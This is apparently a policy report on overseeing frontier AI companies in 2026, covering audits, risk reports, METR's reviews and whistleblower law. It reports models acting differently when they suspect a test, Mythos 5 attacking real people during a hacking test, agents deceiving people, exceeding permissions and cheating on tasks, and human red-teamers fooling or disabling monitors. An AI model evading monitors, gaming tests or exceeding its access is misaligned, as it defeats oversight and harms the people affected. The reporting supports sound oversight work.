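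The behaviour argument depends on whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes what it does. Anthropic looks for this with tools that read a model's internal activity, and a second model then scores the results. In 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 scored high enough to suggest that it had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. Three earlier models scored that high in 32% to 36%. On LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The complaint is fair, because the 43% would hardly matter if test awareness only made the model more careful about formatting, but the good test results would be nearly worthless if it made the model hide sabotage.

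Even the people who run the tests disagree about what the results mean. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking skills, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Newer models have behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested.

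The July incident also shows that a model can be more dangerous when it believes it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspected a test, which makes it harder for a company to build a strong behaviour argument.

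The safeguards argument also has problems. Companies commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) used 25 expert interviews to assess how this oversight would probably change. By December, UK AISI had results from its own tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

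Companies can reduce the shared weakness by collecting evidence that a model cannot easily fake. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI also finds that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and it monitors models during training and internal use as well as giving them fixed tests. Companies can also have a person act as the model, as David Rein of METR did during his three weeks at Anthropic. He could disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes and brainstorming. Rein had no reason to fail on purpose, so his results are evidence about Anthropic's safeguards even if its models recognise every test.

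### When stronger evidence becomes necessary

A company that uses AI to tidy up code needs less assurance than one whose AI runs most of its research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two thresholds and the safeguards companies should have ready before reaching each one. The proposal came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors include researchers at American, Canadian and Chinese institutions, among them Shanghai AI Lab and Tsinghua University.

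A company reaches Threshold One when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether the company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. No company will run that experiment, but managers could estimate the result, and an outsider could ask how they made the estimate.

By then, staff should thoroughly understand how the company trains its systems, tests them and makes sure they are safe. They should rely on AI to assess the safety evidence only if they have a compelling reason to trust that AI. The company should also be able to detect an agent that is seriously misusing computing power, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run. These measures have to work even when agents try to defeat them, unless the company has strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy.

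Threshold Two concerns the speed of improvement. A company crosses it if its agents could quickly reach catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with little computing power and little human help. Clymer and colleagues define each of these terms:

- "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.
- "Little computing power" means less than 100 times what leading developers use for training at the time.
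- "Little human help" means no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give.

Before Threshold Two, companies should be ready to tell their home governments quickly about potentially catastrophic risks from new capabilities, including the capabilities of models in internal use. They should also have security strong enough to stop well-funded attackers, employees and the AI itself from stealing critical software.

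The two thresholds separate risks that depend on a fast takeoff from risks that do not. Sabotage by agents that write most of a company's code is a danger even if progress stays steady. Clymer and colleagues accept that companies may never cross Threshold Two, since better software alone may not produce rapid improvement. They also call the thresholds communication tools, not triggers for action, so a company could cross one and carry on without breaking a promise. They argue that work should start early because most of the safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

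### The risk reports companies publish

Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports are closer to safety cases than system cards are, because Anthropic uses them to argue that catastrophic risk from a set of models is low. Their topics include the automation of research and the danger of a model with bad goals doing high-stakes work. Anthropic also writes a fuller private version, and METR has reviewed several of the reports.

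METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the February 2026 report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the models. When METR (2026) published its review in May, it expected Anthropic to update the public report along the lines the two had already discussed.

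METR had more access when it examined the August report. It agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

In its public report, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but put it below twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the estimate was to two. An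 outside reviewer with access to the private version could at least tell them it was close.

Reviewers who see only a company's own report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they will not discover evidence that the company left out. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report for its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it requested no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions.

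METR's longest investigation inside one company, Anthropic, ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time staff worked on it, holding some fifteen interviews and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. A similar calculation using models from all developers gave a speed-up of only 1.4 times, so Anthropic may be unusual, or its earlier scores may have understated what its models could do.

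If METR is right, Anthropic may be near Threshold One, since it would lose much of its present pace without its agents. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, compared METR's findings with Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that the company seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.

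The public has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they cannot check whether METR interpreted it correctly. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

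### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's four-company assessment, the Frontier Risk Report, covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes it as the first systematic study of what new models could get away with inside the companies that built them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR the access described earlier to models, reasoning and internal data. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on which non-public facts it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

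In the assessment, METR examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence into means (the harmful actions agents can take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards).

To assess means, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and information about how the companies used their agents. Agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. Rein wrote 32 plans for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, half of which would work. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling which ones.

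The evidence on agents' motives was mixed. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. On one very hard programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power. The main worry was therefore that an agent might seize extra computing power to complete a task, with much less concern that it had plans of its own.

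A model's opportunity to misbehave depended on the company. The monitoring systems in use caught many instances of bad behaviour, but their quality varied and they could be disabled or fooled. The best models needed to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so a monitor that read their reasoning was likely to work. Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a badly misaligned model within days, or at most weeks, because the model would have to take many suspicious actions to achieve anything important.

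METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. For these agents, neither the behaviour argument nor the safeguards argument from the model M example was very strong in early 2026. Much of the protection came from the agents' poor judgement, which companies are working hard to improve. METR expected robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

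The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor changes. In other ways the arrangement favoured them:

- Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its information. A reader cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then dropped out.
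- Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information. METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it left out some interesting supporting details without comment.
- METR sometimes held back an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

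METR disclosed these constraints itself and explained that it depends on good relations with the companies. The companies had no interest in exaggerating the danger, so the constraints would mostly hide bad news. They therefore give little reason to doubt that small rogue deployments were possible, but more reason to doubt the reassuring conclusion that larger ones would have failed. METR says it stands by both conclusions.

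METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but no second report seems to have appeared by early December. Its big project that autumn covered Anthropic alone. That leaves the public with a nine-month-old assessment of the other three companies' internal use, made before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Cotra, who helped to lead the four-company assessment, thinks the science is not yet good enough to support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not yet make structured, standard claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on those tests. She wants companies to publish the evidence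 itself, because nobody can develop safety standards from judgements without seeing what they are based on. The redacted assessment that her colleagues published six weeks later could not meet this demand.

### Who could do the checking

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff access much like an employee's. They work in its offices with company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), although Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists what a good evaluator needs, including independence, which rules out owning shares in the company, and expertise in how tests can mislead.

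Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few people. His most serious objection is that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

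METR's record partly addresses this concern. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for the work, and friendship evidently did not stop it from publicly questioning Anthropic's claim not to have crossed a threshold. But even a checker that acts with integrity can lose its access.

In 2024, Dean Ball and Kokotajlo proposed that companies publish safety cases without needing a regulator's approval. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes giving private checkers more authority by having government license private bodies to set standards and certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, but certified companies would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause with their models. Government could withdraw the licence of a body that ignored violations. Specialists could revise their standards much faster than a legislature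 can amend a law.

Ball's bargain works less well for internal models, because a company that keeps its best model for its own research gains little from protection against lawsuits over customers' misuse. Companies could also choose the most lenient body. The threat of losing a licence would discourage that only if officials knew enough to recognise a bad audit, and the Nimrod case shows that an independent adviser can sign off on a safety case without properly checking it.

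Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, unless Congress overrides the law first. Under a voluntary White House agreement, six companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. When the law requires an audit, a company cannot quietly drop out halfway through if it dislikes the findings.

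Annual audits may be too slow, however. METR's estimate implies that in the year after October 2025, Anthropic made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at its earlier pace. If that continued, an auditor returning after a year would find about two years' worth of progress by the old standard. Companies would need to update their safety cases between audits, whenever they gave a model new powers, and the auditor could then check whether they had.

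With today's methods, auditors can check whether staff ran the tests they promised, whether a person really approved each large training run, and whether the public report matches the private one. Deciding whether the tests justify the company's claim is much harder, for the reasons Cotra gives, and requiring an audit by law does not improve the science. The first Illinois audits are therefore likely to reveal more about whether companies keep their promises than about whether their models are safe.

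## Protection for employees who raise concerns

People who expect a fast takeoff put so much weight on whistleblowers because employees can know things that auditors don't. An auditor can check whether a company's public report matches its private one, but may never hear of a test result that staff left out of both. If a company keeps its best model secret, its employees may be the only people who can tell officials that a quarterly summary is false or that an incident went unreported. In *AI 2027*, the public learns of Agent-4 only through a leak.

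*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide to drafting such laws, cites research that whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud in other industries, while internal audits find 16.5%. But fraud is a favourable example, because it is already a crime and accountants know how to recognise it. An engineer worried about an AI model may not be able to name any law the company has broken.

### Illegal conduct and lawful danger

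California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. It does not protect them if they report something dangerous but lawful. In a June 2024 open letter, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected that ordinary protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted the letter.

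SB 53 narrows the gap by creating new duties for companies, which gives employees more violations to report. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee can now report that a company has made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, departed from its own safety framework or failed to report a critical safety incident. SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger that breaks no law.

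Employees have less to report when their company's framework promises little. If a framework promises that a person will approve every large training run and managers quietly drop the practice, any employee can report the violation. If the framework never mentioned approval, dropping it is lawful, and an employee who objects is protected only if their job includes managing catastrophic risks and they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from such a risk.

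SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, is hard for one employee to establish. New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to a single person. SB 53 also limits how the harm can occur. LawAI points out that a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out does not count, however large. An employee who caught an executive using an internal model to seize power, as in the scenario from Stix and colleagues, might have to find some other law that the executive had broken.

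### Who can report, and to whom

When employees report a danger that breaks no law, SB 53 protects only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. That could mean only a small team working on catastrophic risk, or it could include everyone in information security, because the Labor Code counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if it damages only property. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch argue that the state could make up for some of the law's weaknesses through its interpretation. Until a court or the state clarifies who is covered, an engineer who trains models can't be sure of having any protection.

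The law does not cover contractors at all, although AI companies often hire them to attack models and test their safety. It also does not cover employees of outside evaluators. Ganz and Koch would protect both groups, along with former employees, job applicants, board members, and relatives whom a company might punish in place of the person who raised the concern. Protecting relatives matters in the San Francisco area because both members of a couple often work in AI.

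Protection also depends on who receives the report. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) lists four recipients for covered employees: the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own reports on catastrophic risk, but employees can report a violation of law to that office under the general statute.

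Neither law explicitly protects an employee who goes to the press. Going public can have more effect than a confidential report. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that members of Congress called for new rules after an Anthropic researcher spoke publicly about AI escaping human control. Ganz and Koch note that international best practice protects public disclosure when the danger is urgent or the authorities persistently fail to act, but they advise American legislators against including this protection because it has no precedent in the United States.

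SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and share the reports and responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. But the law does not expressly forbid the company from identifying who sent a report. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but must have had reasonable cause for that belief to have a claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes them.

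A report may lead to no action even if the employee who made it is protected. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Ganz and Koch also want the agencies that receive these reports to have technical experts available, since a prosecutor is unlikely to know whether a failed alignment test matters.

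### What happens after retaliation

The strongest remedy in SB 53 is its rule on proof. An employee who sues must first show that a protected report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the report. A judge can also order temporary relief during the case, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees into silence. The company cannot suspend that order by appealing.

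California's fines for retaliation are a weak deterrent for large companies. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each act, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten and a half minutes. Ganz and Koch would instead set fines as a share of revenue and make managers who retaliate criminally liable.

Ganz and Koch also address two risks that are unusually large for AI employees, losing equity and losing a visa. Engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000 a year, of which roughly $245,000 to $317,000 (44–57%) is equity. Courts would probably let a whistleblower recover some lost shares, but the guide recommends making this explicit in legislation. Many employees also depend on their employer for a visa. If they lose their job, they might have to leave the country before a court hears their case, so the guide recommends giving them temporary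 permission to stay.

### The federal bill and the European rules

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced with five co-sponsors from both parties on 15 May 2025, would go further than SB 53 in several ways. It covers violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, and a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Employees would not have to show that more than 50 people might die. According to *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by the senator's office, the bill would protect current and former employees who report concerns to the federal government, including Congress.

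The bill has broad support but has made little progress. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley welcomed a letter of support from 22 groups. MeriTalk reported that a Republican and a Democrat would lead a companion bill in the House. But the Senate bill was still before the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions in June 2026, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* records no action since the bill was referred there on the day Grassley introduced it. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

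The European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act. The directive also covers contractors, former employees and whistleblowers' relatives. Authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give substantive feedback within three months. Ganz and Koch want American agencies to have deadlines too, because potential whistleblowers often stay silent if they expect nobody to act. The directive's main weakness is that it protects only reports about breaches. Whether the AI Act applies to a model that never leaves the company is unresolved, so someone who reports on such a model might not be protected.

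| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU directive | Ganz and Koch's guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Senate bill, in committee | In force | Recommendations |
| Lawful but dangerous conduct | Catastrophic risks only | Substantial and specific dangers | Mostly not covered | Dangers to health, safety or national security |
| People protected | Employees; only some for lawful dangers | Current and former employees, contractors | Workers, contractors, former staff, relatives | All of these, plus outside evaluators |
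| Outside recipients | Attorney general, federal authorities | Federal agencies, Congress | National and EU authorities | Attorney general, agencies, Congress |
| Going to the press | Not explicitly protected | Not a protected route | Protected in limited circumstances | Not recommended in the US |

### The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, OpenAI faced criticism for making departing employees promise never to disparage the company. *OpenAI Exodus* recounts that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo was among those who refused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not. But some former employees had already kept quiet because they believed the threat.

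In July, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, a group of senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation and asked whether OpenAI followed those policies itself.

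SB 53 would now prevent part of this, because it bars frontier developers from making contracts that stop a covered employee from telling the attorney general about a catastrophic risk, or from reporting a violation of law under the general statute. But SB 53 does not forbid a company to pay an employee to stay silent in public, and the federal bill concerns disclosures to government. Under either, Kokotajlo could have signed the agreement and still reported a danger to the authorities, but he might have had to give up the right to write critical articles about OpenAI.

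Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories of the 2024 open letter for giving few details about the recklessness they alleged. The signatories blamed confidentiality agreements. Both points can be true. A confidential route to a regulator is useful in such cases because it lets an employee hand over details that would be unsafe or unlawful to publish, and lets somebody check them.

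### The October 2026 dismissals

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that their dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not connect the dismissals to METR or the attack (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing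 messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, 2026). *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He says "talking to METR was my job". In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three say Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received access for recruiting and had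 asked for its removal, and when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

In Korbak's case the two accounts may describe the same conduct. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say the company was still developing its rules during the investigation. The written policies from that summer would resolve much of the dispute, but OpenAI has not released the details of its case. The disappearing messages give OpenAI some grounds for suspicion, but they do not show what the researchers sent, and their deletion may have destroyed evidence that could have cleared the researchers.

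None of the laws and proposals in the table would clearly protect an employee for talking to METR or Redwood Research. Neither organisation is a government body or has authority over OpenAI's staff. The guide protects evaluators who make reports but does not list them among the outside bodies that can receive reports. The researchers' best claim under SB 53 would be based on what they said inside OpenAI. They probably count as covered employees, and Balesni says he discussed his work with executives and board members. If he had warned them of a catastrophic risk and could show that this contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove its case with clear and convincing evidence, and its public statements so far would not be enough.

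The guide recommends protecting "duty speech", meaning concerns that employees raise as a routine part of their work. Without that protection, a company can argue that a safety researcher who reports a dangerous test result was only doing their job, not blowing the whistle. Korbak's contact with METR raised a different problem, because it was ordinary cooperation between a company and its evaluator. He needed written rules about what he could share, and the researchers now ask OpenAI to provide such rules for everyone.

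OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. According to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, the main official reason was a document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. He says the company told him that he was fired rather than warned because of a memo he had written about its security. If his account is right, the federal bill's protection for reports of security lapses would suit his case better than SB 53, which would require him to connect the lapses to a catastrophe.

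On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to say what the three people it had fired had shared and with whom. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) argues that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This overstates their control a little, since Hugging Face was free to speak about the attack on it.

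### Secrets, mistakes and shrinking teams

Companies have good reason to fear leaks. Shortly before news of the Signal chats broke, police arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. An employee who publishes a model's design or a weakness in its monitoring could help a thief, whatever the employee's motive. That risk is a strong argument against protecting every disclosure to outsiders, but a much weaker one against protecting confidential reports to a regulator, which can reveal security failures the company has ignored. But the regulator must keep the information safe, and LawAI notes that California does not require confidentiality or anonymity for reports made through outside channels.

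Employees can also be wrong. Someone who sees one alarming test may not know that a colleague has already explained it, and an investigation takes staff away from other safety work. Careless accusations are not protected, because the employee's belief must be reasonable. Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, also runs a service that lets employees anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information, which should catch some mistakes before anyone contacts a regulator.

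The House Democrats' letter, citing *The New York Times*, says two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. SB 53 might not have protected those employees, because poor monitoring is not illegal unless it breaks the company's framework or another law, and they would have struggled to show that it posed a catastrophic risk.

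Automation weakens whistleblowing by reducing the number of employees who know about a secret, and better legal protection can only partly offset this. Suppose 200 employees know about a dangerous secret, as in *AI 2027*, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If automation reduces the group to ten, the chance falls to 18%. Stronger protection that raised each person's chance of reporting to 10% would raise the group's chance to only 65%. The 2% and 10% rates are invented, and the true rates for a small group might be lower, because a company could choose its members for loyalty and could easily guess which of ten people had sent an anonymous report.

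The remaining employees may also know less. If AI agents run the experiments and other AI systems check the results, a person can work on the project without seeing the evidence of any sabotage. Employees could still report that nobody was checking the agents' work, but under SB 53 most of them would have clear protection only if the company had promised to check it.

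## Government insight into automated research

As automation shrinks the group of employees who know what a company's AI is doing, government could send its own people to inspect the work. It would need reports from the company, staff who can understand them, and legal authority to act on them. For example, Northfield, the invented company from the sample disclosure, did not report the total number of changes to its training code. The agency would need staff skilled enough to notice the omission and the authority to demand the total if Northfield refused to supply it.

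An agency can have authority over AI models without knowing how companies use them internally. In 2026 the US government used its authority far more readily than it gathered information about that use.

### Getting the reports

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the legal research group LawAI, argues that governments should prepare to regulate AI without yet restricting it. Chan and colleagues take a similar view, but Winter and Bullock go further. They want governments to spend almost without limit on preparation while asking very little of companies, and they think even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would be worth the money. This is a good argument against a tiny budget, but it is little use for deciding what to fund, because it would justify almost any programme with a small chance of helping.

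Winter and Bullock list information-gathering powers first. Like Charnock and colleagues, they want companies to publish some information and report more sensitive details to an agency in confidence. They would leave detailed reporting to the federal government, since few states have the staff to protect or use such reports.

The federal government came close to adopting such a requirement. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring companies that build the most advanced models to report their safety test results and how they protect model weights. The rule would have covered models used only internally, since it applied whether or not the company sold the model. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send BIS one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes but did not object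 to the basic idea.

BIS based the proposal on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Some conservatives objected to using the Act this way, and the government dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The next president can end a reporting duty that rests on an executive order. A statute would last longer, but Congress passes few of them (27 in 2023).

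A reporting law must also define who has to report. Winter and Bullock would let an agency write and update the definition. They cite SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base model apparently cost less than $6 million for its final training run. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the smaller one excludes earlier experiments. Still, automated research could bring more powerful models below such a threshold, since one of its purposes is to find cheaper ways to train them. But letting an agency redefine whom it regulates gives it more power and makes small companies less certain that it will leave them alone.

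### Staff who can understand them

IFP would give most of this work to CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. IFP recommends that Congress provide CAISI with at least $84 million a year, enough for 184 staff. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, has suggested a similar $50–100 million. IFP says managing a response to fully automated research would probably take much more than its recommended minimum.

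Divided equally, $84 million is about $457,000 per employee, which has to cover computing and offices as well as salaries. Even if all of it went to salaries, pay would be about $100,000 below the median that Anthropic's engineers report, so CAISI would have to recruit people who want the work for reasons other than money. Winter and Bullock suggest creating a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the government could call in during an emergency, and making temporary transfers from companies easier. Both would bring in expertise quickly, but some of these experts would own shares in the companies they were judging, or hope to return to them.

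The most useful part of IFP's plan for automated research is placing CAISI staff inside the companies. They would learn about major research projects, internal deployments and how seriously managers take risk, including things that nobody had reported in writing. If CAISI sent a third of its 184 staff to six companies, each would have about ten, compared with the six people METR has at Anthropic. IFP leaves open whether a company could refuse to admit them or send them home. Without a legal right to stay, they would be in the same weak position as METR.

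IFP considers CAISI's autonomy more important than its size. It wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official, so that warnings would not have to pass through several offices. CAISI would also supply tests and advice to agencies with expertise in particular dangers, such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for biology and the Treasury for finance. In return, the National Security Agency (NSA) would share data on how much AI helps its codebreakers, giving CAISI some evidence of AI's usefulness that did not come from the companies selling it.

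Some of CAISI's proposed roles conflict. IFP wants it to fund safety work at the companies, for example by subsidising computing power for alignment teams, and also to advise on export controls for the companies' products. Engineers might speak frankly to an agency that helps pay for their experiments, but they would be more careful if its advice could also stop their company from selling a model abroad.

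### What the government did in 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the leading role to agencies other than CAISI. It told the NSA to develop classified tests of models' hacking skills and decide which models were strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency were to design a voluntary framework for examining those models, while the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, was only to be consulted. The order also put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* questions that choice because much of the government's technical expertise in cybersecurity lies in agencies that the Treasury only has to consult.

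Under the order, a company can ask whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model. It can also give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. A company could therefore volunteer an internal model, but the 30-day window depends on a planned release date, and a model the company never plans to share has none. The tests also measure hacking, which is the wrong skill for monitoring automated research. A model that can automate AI research would probably be good at hacking too, but officials could not learn from a hacking test how much research it was doing.

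Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a much stronger power. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had released on 9 June. It did so after officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, according to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic disputed the government's reasons but complied by disabling both models for all customers. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review.

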